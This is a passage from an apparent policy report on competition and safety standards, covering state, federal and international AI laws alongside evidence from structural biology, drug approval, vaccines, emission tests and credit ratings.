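New York gave up its strictest rules to match California's laxer law, which resembles a race to the bottom, but Governor Hochul gave a different reason for the amendments. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the technology industry had also pressed for changes. Companies could have done so even if California had no law, although California's law gave them a convenient alternative to point to.

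The details suggest that New York was copying California rather than racing it to lower standards. New York also adopted California's rules where they were more demanding, including the report that developers must publish with each new model and the regular summaries of risks from internal use. It kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. A state trying to undercut California would have had no reason to do any of this. But New York's final rules were weaker than those its legislature had passed, so copying a moderate law can lower standards too.

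California's law, SB 53, had become weaker before New York copied it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. No other state had a comparable law in force at the time. Fear of losing AI companies to those states may explain the changes, but so could lobbying within California.

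Illinois moved in the opposite direction and is the best example so far of a de jure California effect in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They already had to comply with California's law, so a similar one in Illinois added relatively little to their costs, and an OpenAI representative told state senators that aligned state laws could create a de facto national direction. This is close to what Bradford describes, except that the exporters in Bradford's account want to burden competitors that have escaped the strict rules, whereas most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's large American competitors also sell in California.

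Illinois also had its own reasons to act. Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the president were unwilling to regulate, and the bill passed the state House unanimously. It is hard to call this a race to the top, because nothing suggests that Illinois would have lost anything to California by having weaker rules.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace all three laws by preempting them, which means passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Many states had already made the federal minimum standards for pollution control their own maximum. Preemption would similarly prevent every state from exceeding the federal standard, even those that wanted stricter rules.

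In 2025, Congress considered and rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters had warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a narrower draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

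The House draft's ban on development laws would affect the kind of rule that states have written. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53, which focuses on the development of frontier models, with Colorado's AI law, which also regulates how companies deploy high-risk systems. Under the draft, states might keep some power over what companies sell, but they would have much less over how companies train their models. The draft's own duties resemble California's, so a California effect on federal law could help end California's law.

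Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. None of the three states has the power to block unsafe models. Preemption could therefore raise or lower the standard that developers face, depending on what the federal law requires. If it overrode state laws and put little in their place, the states could not fill the gap.

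Abiri argues that governments remove safeguards because they fear another country will get ahead, and that each country's decision makes the others more afraid. Abiri quotes OpenAI warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and describes American officials pressing allies to regulate less. Abiri also thinks giving up safety for speed is a bad trade, because a country that did so might not keep its lead for long. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

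But statements like these are weak evidence that China's conduct caused American policy. Companies that dislike regulation and politicians who oppose it on principle have reason to mention China whether or not the threat is real. Companies also have a simpler domestic motive for preemption, since they would prefer one set of rules to fifty. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found in the summer of 2026 that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. All three also wanted outside testing of frontier models, so they weren't seeking preemption just to avoid regulation.

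The Trump administration's conduct fits neither reading neatly. It publicly supported deregulation, citing the race with China, but Axios reports that it intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models because it feared cyberattacks. If fear of China had been the only consideration, officials would have let American companies release their models as fast as possible.

### Europe delays and China plans

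The EU's AI Act looked like a strong candidate for a Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing before it passed, estimated that the EU would have at least 15% of the world AI market and noted that multinational companies dominate the industry. They expected the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems to affect products sold outside Europe in some fields, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They were more doubtful about credit scoring, where markets are already regional, and about systems that governments buy.

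The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are mostly product rules. A company must show that its system meets requirements for things such as accuracy, record-keeping and cybersecurity before selling it in the EU. The European Commission estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk. The version of the Act passed in 2024 also put duties on developers of general-purpose models, and those duties are closer to the American states' development rules.

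In July 2026, the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules before they took effect. They will now apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So the forecast about high-risk systems hasn't had a proper test, because companies don't yet have to follow the rules they were expected to spread.

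Fear of falling behind the United States and China could explain the delay. Vice President JD Vance had warned European governments in 2025 against rules that would slow AI development, and the EU's own AI plan that year focused largely on competitiveness. But the bodies writing the technical standards were also running late, so companies would have had to comply without detailed guidance, which would have been a reason for delay even if Europe had no rivals.

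The same amendment banned apps that use AI to create fake nude images of people, which suggests that the EU wasn't loosening all its rules. But the ban is weak evidence about competitive pressure, because it has almost no effect on Europe's major AI companies. If the EU postpones the rules again once the standards are ready, competition will be a more convincing explanation.

China has announced a move in the other direction. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards would cover both how companies develop a model and what they sell. The plan fits poorly with the view, which Abiri cites, that China has kept its AI rules lenient to avoid holding back its companies. It could be a response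 to foreign laws, since China has often borrowed from European ones, but the Chinese government has its own reasons to want control over powerful technology. The plan is not yet law, and even a strict law might go unenforced.

Chinese rules probably wouldn't spread through foreign companies. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that these companies often already make separate products for the Chinese market, so they could follow China's rules there and ignore them elsewhere. Chinese companies might still spread the rules through their exports.

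With so few governments and only about two years of AI laws, nobody can run the regressions that researchers used for pollution and labor rights. Governments have both tightened and loosened their rules so far, and each change has a plausible domestic explanation. It is therefore too early to say that governments adopt lax AI rules because others have, even though their officials often talk as if they must.

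The lawmakers behind the three state laws expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they therefore asked the leading AI developers to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development, with outside parties checking that everyone kept to it.

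## What racing to be first does to quality in science and drug development

The common limit on the pace of AI development that those lawmakers asked for makes sense if hurrying makes developers careless. Studies of governments can't show much about this, because a state that relaxes its pollution rules isn't racing to be first. Scientists often are, because they get credit mainly for publishing a discovery before anyone else, and they call being beaten to it getting "scooped". Drug companies also want to be first, but they can't sell a new drug until a regulator has checked it.

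### When to stop working on a discovery

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model two scientists who work on the same project without seeing each other's progress. Each decides how long to let the work mature before publishing. More time makes the work better but gives the rival more chance to publish first. Each scientist chooses the time m that maximizes

expected credit = e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πA + (1 − π)B]

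P is the project's potential, meaning how important the question is. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises toward 1 with time. A is the share of credit for finishing first, and B is the smaller share for finishing second. π is the chance of finishing first, which falls as m rises. The first term makes credit worth a little less the later it arrives.

Suppose a biologist would reach 80% of a project's potential in six months and 95% in a year, and that second place earns half as much credit as first. If we ignore the small loss from delay, a biologist with no rival should take the year. With a rival, suppose the biologist has a 70% chance of finishing first after six months but only a 30% chance after a year. Stopping at six months then has an expected value of 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.68, while taking the year has an expected value of 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.62, so the biologist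 should publish the weaker version.

A project's potential multiplies everything in the formula, so it doesn't directly affect when scientists stop working on the project. But scientists put more effort into starting important projects, which makes a rival more likely. The model therefore predicts that they will do their hastiest work on the most important questions.

### Measuring quality in the Protein Data Bank

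To test this, researchers need a way to measure how well scientists carried out a project, regardless of how interesting it was. Few fields have such a measure, but structural biology does. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal of a protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that grew from seven structures when it opened in 1971 to nearly 150,000 by 2018.

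Hill and Stein combine three of the archive's quality measures into one index. The first, resolution, is the finest detail the X-ray data can distinguish. The second, R-free, measures how poorly the model fits a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third counts places where the model bends the protein chain at angles that are probably wrong. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't exaggerate them. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that these scores are available even for projects that were scooped and never published, so the data include work by teams that lost the race.

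Potential is harder to measure. Hill and Stein predict how many citations a structure will get in its first three years, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers already discuss it. These predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citations. To measure competition, they look for cases where two teams had deposited structures of the same protein before either result became public.

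Among ordinary university and company laboratories, a project at the 90th percentile of potential was about 60% more likely to be in a race than one at the 10th percentile (roughly 10% against 6%). Scientists finished the high-potential project more than two months faster, in a process that typically takes 1.8 years from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. Its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter if quality scores follow a bell curve.

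A difference like this can matter for medicine, because chemists who design a drug to fit a protein generally need a structure with a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures fall short of that.

### Competition or difficulty?

The difficulty of working on important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. When Hill and Stein adjust for the size of each protein, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrinks by only about a tenth. Some of the gap may arise because careless scientists choose fashionable projects. When Hill and Stein compare projects led by the same scientist, the gap remains but falls to about 0.5 standard deviations.

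Their best evidence comes from scientists with less reason to race. Since the early 2000s, governments have funded "structural genomics" groups to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and mostly want to get the data out. If important proteins were harder for everyone to map, the quality of these groups' work should fall as a protein's potential rises, by the same amount as other scientists' work does.

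| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures that appear in a paper | 83% | 19% |
| Extra time on high-potential projects | About 2.5 months less | About 2 months more |
| Quality of high-potential projects | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.3 standard deviations lower |

Quality falls in both groups, but more than twice as far in the ordinary laboratories as in the structural genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a conservative estimate because the structural genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first. The structural genomics groups differ in other ways too, such as having larger teams and choosing simpler proteins. But on low-potential projects, where there is little competition, the quality of their work is about the same as the ordinary laboratories',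 which makes those differences a less likely explanation.

When Hill and Stein directly compare structures that were in a race with structures that weren't, they find no significant difference in quality, which seems to count against the theory. They argue that scientists hurry because they fear being in a race, and scientists in a secretive field rarely know whether they are in one. A biologist who rushed to beat a rival that didn't exist therefore counts as having no competition in this comparison.

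To get around this, they compare human proteins with similar proteins from other species. Human proteins attract more competition because they are more useful in medicine. A race is 3.3 percentage points more likely for a human protein, and work on human proteins is about two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. The method assumes that competition is the only reason for the lower quality, which is hard to prove. But human proteins are, if anything, slightly simpler than the others, so difficulty probably doesn't explain it.

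### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also surveyed 309 structural biologists, randomly varying the scenario they read. Those who imagined a project headed for a top journal put the chance of having a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for a project headed for an ordinary journal. In a separate question, those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely.

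The effect on quality was much smaller. Scientists who expected a rival scored 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions, such as proofreading and reviewing their analysis. They scored 5% to 10% lower on the two more substantial precautions, repeating key experiments and running additional ones. These drops are oddly small for people giving up a third of their time. They may expect to work longer hours or do each check less thoroughly, or they may not want to admit to cutting corners.

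The survey also went to scientists in other fields, including ecology, immunology and optics, and got 8,237 complete responses in all. Competition made scientists plan to finish sooner in every field and to do fewer checks in nearly every field. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted responded, but random assignment still makes the comparison between scenarios fair among those who did.

### The cost of doing it twice

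Hill and Stein find that later scientists recover about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, judging by the best structure eventually deposited for each protein. But the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average, and it is expensive because biologists usually can't improve a poor structure without growing a new crystal and starting again.

This makes rushing more wasteful here than in fields where people can build directly on rough work. Suppose a careful structure takes a year and a rushed one takes six months. If one team rushes and a second team then spends a year producing the careful version, the two have spent 18 months on something the first could have done in 12.

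Hill and Stein estimate that the rushed versions have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. The low figure covers only the roughly 19,000 repeats that clearly improved on the original, and the high figure covers all 55,000 or so repeats. Using lower and higher estimates of the cost per structure widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. By comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

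Even the low figure may overstate the waste from racing. Scientists would have redone some structures anyway as equipment improved, and a rough early structure can be useful until a better one is available. Hill and Stein don't claim that science has too much competition overall, since competition also encourages scientists to work hard and publish their findings.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding these races. When a team announced that it had crystallized a protein, other teams usually let it finish the structure without competition. Teams still competed to grow the crystal, which was the uncertain part of the work, but the team that succeeded could then take its time on the structure, where patience improves the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

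### Second place pays better than scientists expect

How much scientists should hurry depends on what they lose by coming second. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), measures that loss using 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, both teams had finished the structure before either result became public. Who published first was hard to predict from the teams' experience or reputation, so it is reasonable to treat later differences between the teams as effects of winning or losing.

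Losing teams were 20% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, and their papers got 21% fewer citations. They still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas most theories of scientific races assume that the loser gets nothing. Much of the penalty came from journal editors, who seem to reject papers on a discovery that someone else has just published. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the citation gap was only about 5%.

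Losing a race did more harm to scientists who were early in their careers. Their later work got 32% fewer citations, compared with 13% fewer for veterans. Reputation could also matter more than winning. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 66% of their combined citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 47%, less than the laboratory it beat.

Scientists think losing is much worse than this. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists to imagine being scooped by a paper in the journal *Science*. On average, they expected 59% fewer citations than the winner. They also put their chance of being scooped between finishing a project and publishing it at about one in four, while the rate in the most comparable projects was 8%. Some of this gap may exist because scientists count looser kinds of overlap than the study does, but that doesn't explain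 why they overestimate the loss of citations.

Mistaken beliefs like these could by themselves cause a rush. In the earlier example, the biologist's best choice depends on how much credit second place earns.

| Credit for second place, compared with first | Value of finishing in six months | Value of taking a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79%, as measured | 0.75 | 0.81 | Take the year |
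| 41%, as scientists expect | 0.66 | 0.56 | Publish at six months |

With these invented numbers, a biologist who knew the real penalty for finishing second would do careful work even with a rival close behind. Journals could help by publicizing the real figures or by making second place more valuable. *PLOS Biology*, for example, now considers papers that confirm a recently published study.

### Drug review deadlines

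A scientist who publishes first gets the credit even if the work turns out to be poor, but a drug company that finishes first still has to persuade a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Being first gains the company nothing if its trials are too weak to pass. However, each month of review delays sales for the company and treatment for patients, so there is also pressure to speed up the review.

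Under a 1992 law, companies began paying fees toward the cost of FDA drug reviews, and the agency agreed to deadlines in return. It aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether the deadlines made FDA reviewers careless. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The figure for the other drugs was 3%.

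The FDA disputed the data. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency couldn't reproduce the results and that a senior official pointed out that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter acknowledged some mistakes, including four or five missed warnings, but also found errors in the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

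That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the second group's rate, about four drugs in the first group would have had problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra drugs. A few disputed warnings could change it considerably. Reviewers may also take longer over drugs that worry them, so doubtful drugs would reach the deadline more often even if the deadline didn't affect anyone's judgment.

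Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the work with a richer dataset and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data and more controls, they found no statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. The deadlines clearly caused approvals to bunch up, but it is still uncertain whether they made the decisions worse.

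Reviewers also seem to rush when no official deadline is near. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) find that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that patients later suffer more harm from drugs approved in these surges. They suggest that reviewers are trying to finish pending work. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

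The FDA responded that the pattern was mostly an old one. Before the 1992 law, almost 40% of its approvals came in December, and they have been more spread out since, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. If so, the official deadlines may have reduced the December rush while creating a new rush to meet them.

The FDA sometimes accepts weaker evidence on purpose. Its accelerated approval program lets patients with serious diseases get a drug before the company has shown that it helps them live longer or better, as long as it improves an earlier sign, such as tumor size. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that more than 80% of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and that drugs from the FDA's faster programs, including this one, lead to safety actions after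 approval more often than drugs from the standard process. That may be a reasonable risk for someone with a deadly cancer and no good treatment.

These studies are evidence about how haste affects the people who check a product. None of them measures competition between drug companies, and a regulator can be hasty even when it has no rivals.

### When regulators compete for applicants

National drug regulators in Europe have had to compete with each other, unlike the FDA, which has no competitor for the American market. Since 1995, a company that wants to sell a drug in several EU countries has often been able to choose which national agency does the main assessment. The other countries are then expected to accept the result unless they see a serious risk to public health. The chosen agency earns a fee, and some agencies have depended heavily on fees. Fees provided all of the British agency's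 funding while Britain was part of this system.

Abraham and Lewis (2000), in *Regulating Medicines in Europe*, argued from interviews with regulators and industry scientists that agencies competed for the fees from drug reviews by working faster. As when American states compete for company charters, the fee goes to one place while people elsewhere bear the risk of a bad decision, in this case patients across Europe.

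Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse, though. An agency can use its fees to hire more reviewers, and a company may choose an agency for its expertise, since other countries are less likely to object to an assessment they trust. Those countries can also send a serious dispute to a European committee, which limits how lax any one agency can be. There is clearer evidence that agencies compete on speed than that they lower safety standards.

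### The race for a COVID-19 vaccine

In 2020, companies and governments had unusually strong reasons to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly. Thousands of people were dying every day, the first successful vaccines would bring in billions of dollars, and President Trump was suggesting that one might be ready before the November election.

In June, the FDA announced that a vaccine would have to reduce cases of COVID-19 by at least 50%, with a margin of error that ruled out a true figure of 30% or less. The second requirement stopped companies from relying on small trials. If 5 vaccinated people and 10 people in an equally large placebo group fell ill, the vaccine would appear to be 50% effective, but 15 cases would be too few to rule out that it did harm. A vaccine that appeared 50% effective would need roughly 150 cases to pass, which meant testing tens of thousands of people.

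On September 8, the heads of nine companies jointly pledged to seek approval only after a large trial, designed to meet the standards of regulators such as the FDA, had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. The pledge had no penalties, and it mostly committed them to what the FDA already required.

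The pledge was still useful to the companies. A harmful vaccine from one company could have made people afraid of all the others, much as one firm's accidents drove away its rival's customers in the two-firm example. The pledge also made it harder for politicians to push a vaccine through early, because a company that went along would have publicly broken its word. In October, after a delay at the White House, the FDA added that companies should follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, which made authorization before the election practically impossible.

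Russia, by contrast, approved a vaccine on August 11 and called it Sputnik V, after the satellite the Soviet Union launched before the United States had put one in space. By then, researchers had tested the vaccine on 76 people and hadn't started the large trial.

| | Sputnik V in Russia | Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First approval or authorization | August 11, 2020 | December 11, 2020 |
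| People in trials by then | 76 | About 44,000 |
| Effectiveness in the large trial | 92%, reported six months after approval | 95%, reported before authorization |

Sputnik V seems to have worked well, although outside scientists questioned some of the trial data. Russia could not have known this when it approved the vaccine in August, and approving a worse vaccine the same way might have been a disaster. Early approval also gained Russia less than it might seem, because mass vaccination didn't begin until December.

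The FDA did not lower its own standard in response to Russia's laxity, even though the Russian vaccine's name, Sputnik, invited that kind of rivalry. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a reckless competitor forces everyone else to be reckless, though one case can't show how regulators usually behave.

Companies in the United States and Europe sped up in other ways. They overlapped stages of testing that normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, this would have wasted money rather than endangered patients.

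AstraZeneca had signed the pledge, but promising to run a large trial doesn't prevent mistakes in running it. The company accidentally gave some participants half a dose, which Hill and Stein think probably happened because of the rush. Scientists said the error made them trust the results less. The FDA never authorized the vaccine.

### What the gatekeeper changed

Pfizer could win its race only by finishing a trial that met the FDA's standard, whereas structural biologists could win theirs with a rough structure. Competition therefore pushed Pfizer to complete the safety work sooner rather than skip it. The FDA could insist on its standard because the companies couldn't sell to American customers without its approval. A regulator with this power still faces pressure from deadlines, fees and politicians, and approving a drug before sale doesn't guarantee that a factory will keep making it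 properly for years afterward.

Hill and Stein's work is good evidence for the assumption that caution slows work down, although the vaccine makers showed that spending money can sometimes speed work up without making it less careful. It is less helpful on whether competitors become less careful when their rivals do, because the scientists hurried when they thought they had a rival but couldn't see how careful that rival was being.

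The protein data also make it harder to assume that the market rewards safety. Anyone can look up the quality of a structure in the Protein Data Bank, but competition still lowered quality because credit depended more on being first than on quality. Publishing safety test results for AI systems might likewise do little to improve safety if customers care mainly about which model is most capable.

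The assumption that whoever finishes first takes most of the prize was wrong in structural biology, but scientists believed something close to it and acted accordingly. Evidence that latecomers do well in AI would therefore reduce the pressure to race only if developers believed it.

The FDA is the clearest example so far of an effective floor. It could keep a vaccine off the market until the company had shown that the vaccine worked. None of the three state AI laws gives anyone a similar power.

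## What happens when quality is hidden or the inspector is paid by the inspected

Patients can't tell from a tablet whether its manufacturer has become careless since the FDA approved the drug. This makes safety a hidden quality, one that buyers can't judge before or even after purchase. A patient who gets worse after taking a weak pill will probably blame the illness. Price competition tends to erode hidden quality, because a company that spends less on it can charge less without losing customers.

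An expert can inspect the product or the factory on the buyers' behalf. But if the inspected company chooses and pays the expert, competition between experts can make the inspections lenient.

### Generic drugs and the price of a careful factory

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug that no longer has patent protection. The FDA treats the approved versions of a generic as interchangeable, so pharmacies and hospitals have little reason to pay more for one than another.

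Suppose a pill costs 10 cents to make carefully and 8 cents to make carelessly, and the careful version is worth 5 cents more to buyers. If buyers can tell the pills apart, a careful company can charge 12 cents and still beat a careless rival that charges 8, because buyers would pay 4 cents more for a pill worth 5 cents more to them. If they can't, the careless company can charge 9 cents and take all the business. The careful company would lose a cent per pill by matching that price, so it has to cut corners or leave the market. Even if competition pushes the price down to 8 cents, buyers save only 2 cents compared with a careful pill sold at cost, and they get a pill worth 5 cents less to them.

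An FDA-led task force described the real market similarly in a 2019 report on drug shortages. It concluded that the market doesn't reward manufacturers for mature quality systems, which catch problems early and keep production reliable. Buyers know the price of each version of a drug but little about how well each factory is run. The task force was mainly explaining why factories break down and drugs run short, but the same lack of reward could also lead to harmful pills.

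Ball (2025), a management professor, told a Senate committee that researchers long had difficulty testing this because they rarely knew where a drug was made. Ball and four colleagues linked reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalization, disability and death, to the plants that made the drugs. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025), they compared drugs from richer and poorer countries, using a sample that included 2,443 generics, according to ScienceAlert. Drugs made in India had 54% more serious adverse events than equivalent drugs made in the United States, after adjusting for the volume sold.

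Generics that had long been on the market were responsible for the difference, according to a news release from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business. Gray told the Indianapolis Business Journal that competition to hold down costs intensifies as drugs age and become cheaper, which may compromise their quality. This fits the pill example, but the study compared places of manufacture rather than levels of competition. Weaker oversight could also explain the result. The FDA has usually arranged its overseas inspections in advance, and Technology Networks' *Generic drugs produced in India linked to more severe adverse events* notes that this may let manufacturers hide problems.

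Adverse event reports are also imperfect evidence because they include events whether or not the drug caused them, and many events go unreported. These flaws would distort the comparison if, for example, doctors were more likely to report problems with Indian drugs.

An alliance of 23 large Indian drug companies objected that the FDA applies the same approval standards in both countries and that Indian factories face far more scrutiny, according to Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards quality not region dependent*. The first point doesn't address what factories do after approval, which is the study's main subject. The second conflicts with the study's account of announced inspections, although a factory can be inspected often and still know when inspectors are coming.

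The 54% figure is an average, and a few bad factories could produce it. If 90% of Indian production were as safe as American production, the other 10% would need 6.4 times the American rate of adverse events to raise the average by 54%. Ball wants the FDA to publish both the country of manufacture and the quality of each drug, so that buyers can reward good manufacturers. If a few factories cause most of the harm, the quality information would be much more useful than the country, and publishing the country would also drive buyers away from India's many careful manufacturers.

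### Emission tests in New York

New York requires car owners to have their exhaust systems tested at private garages and dealers licensed by the state. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price but can still attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

A station may gain much more from passing a car than the price of the test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), owners were 11% less likely to return to a station the following year if it had failed their car. A car can need more than $2,000 of service and repairs a year, and garages typically keep about half of that after direct costs. A failed test can also bring in repair work, but the owner can have the repairs done elsewhere.

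Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, each additional rival led a station to pass about 1 more in every 100 cars that should have failed. Adjusting for mileage, neighborhood, and the car's make, model and age raised the estimate to 0.09 points.

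Stations in busy areas might pass more cars for innocent reasons, such as having better mechanics. Bennett and colleagues checked this by looking at groups that should respond differently if stations were competing for customers:

| Group | Why it should respond differently | Effect of one more nearby rival on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that test only their owner's vehicles | They have no customers to lose | No significant increase |
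| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | Looser test rules make cheating easier | Up 0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | Stricter test rules make cheating harder | Almost none |
| Stations open for a year or less | They need to win customers | Up 0.29 points |
| Established stations | They already have customers | Up 0.07 points |

The difference between older and newer cars is the most convincing evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car's computer has finished checking itself. Cars from before the 2001 model year could pass with two indicators unfinished and newer ones with only one, so the trick worked better on older cars. Innocent explanations, such as better mechanics, would not predict such a sharp change at that model year.

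New stations led this race to the bottom only where they had rivals nearby. Those with no rival within 0.2 miles were about 1 percentage point stricter than established stations.

Even so, nearby competition explains only a small part of the leniency. Earlier studies of an older, easily manipulated test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. A station with no close rivals still wants repeat customers, who can drive a few miles to another station. Limiting the number of stations would therefore leave most of the leniency in place.

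### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors use ratings for free, while the company that issues the debt usually pays for them. Patterson (2014) points out in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* that issuers want high ratings rather than accurate ones. If competition makes agencies more generous with their ratings, it serves the paying customers, as competition normally does.

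Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated credit rating. Fitch, a smaller competitor, then grew from less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth across industries to test whether Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings where they faced more competition.

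Credit ratings were modestly higher in industries where Fitch had a larger share. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher, about one in five companies had a rating one step higher, for example A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared the same companies over time and adjusted for their finances, the figure fell to one in nine. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

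Ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. This loss matters more than the higher ratings, because investors could adjust if they knew all ratings had risen by one step, but they couldn't recover information the ratings no longer contained.

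Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened the rating agencies' reason to protect their reputations. Investors may take years to discover that a rating was wrong. An agency that expects large future profits has a lot to lose if investors stop trusting it, but competition shrinks those profits and makes it more tempting to please a customer now.

Other economists later used the same measure of competition but accounted differently for unobserved features of each industry, and they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. This casts doubt on the claim that competition raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn acknowledge that their results cover ordinary corporate bonds, so they are little evidence about the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

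Competition seems to have improved judgments in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found benefits among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice and whose short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong. Who pays and how quickly mistakes show may therefore matter more than the number of competitors. Regulation can also help. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that DBRS, a smaller agency, rated government debt relatively leniently to gain business, but that regulatory pressure on agencies reduced this leniency.

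### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its more heavily polluting plants have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $850, but plants paid about $510 on average, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Some reputable auditors had left the business because they couldn't report accurately at a profit.

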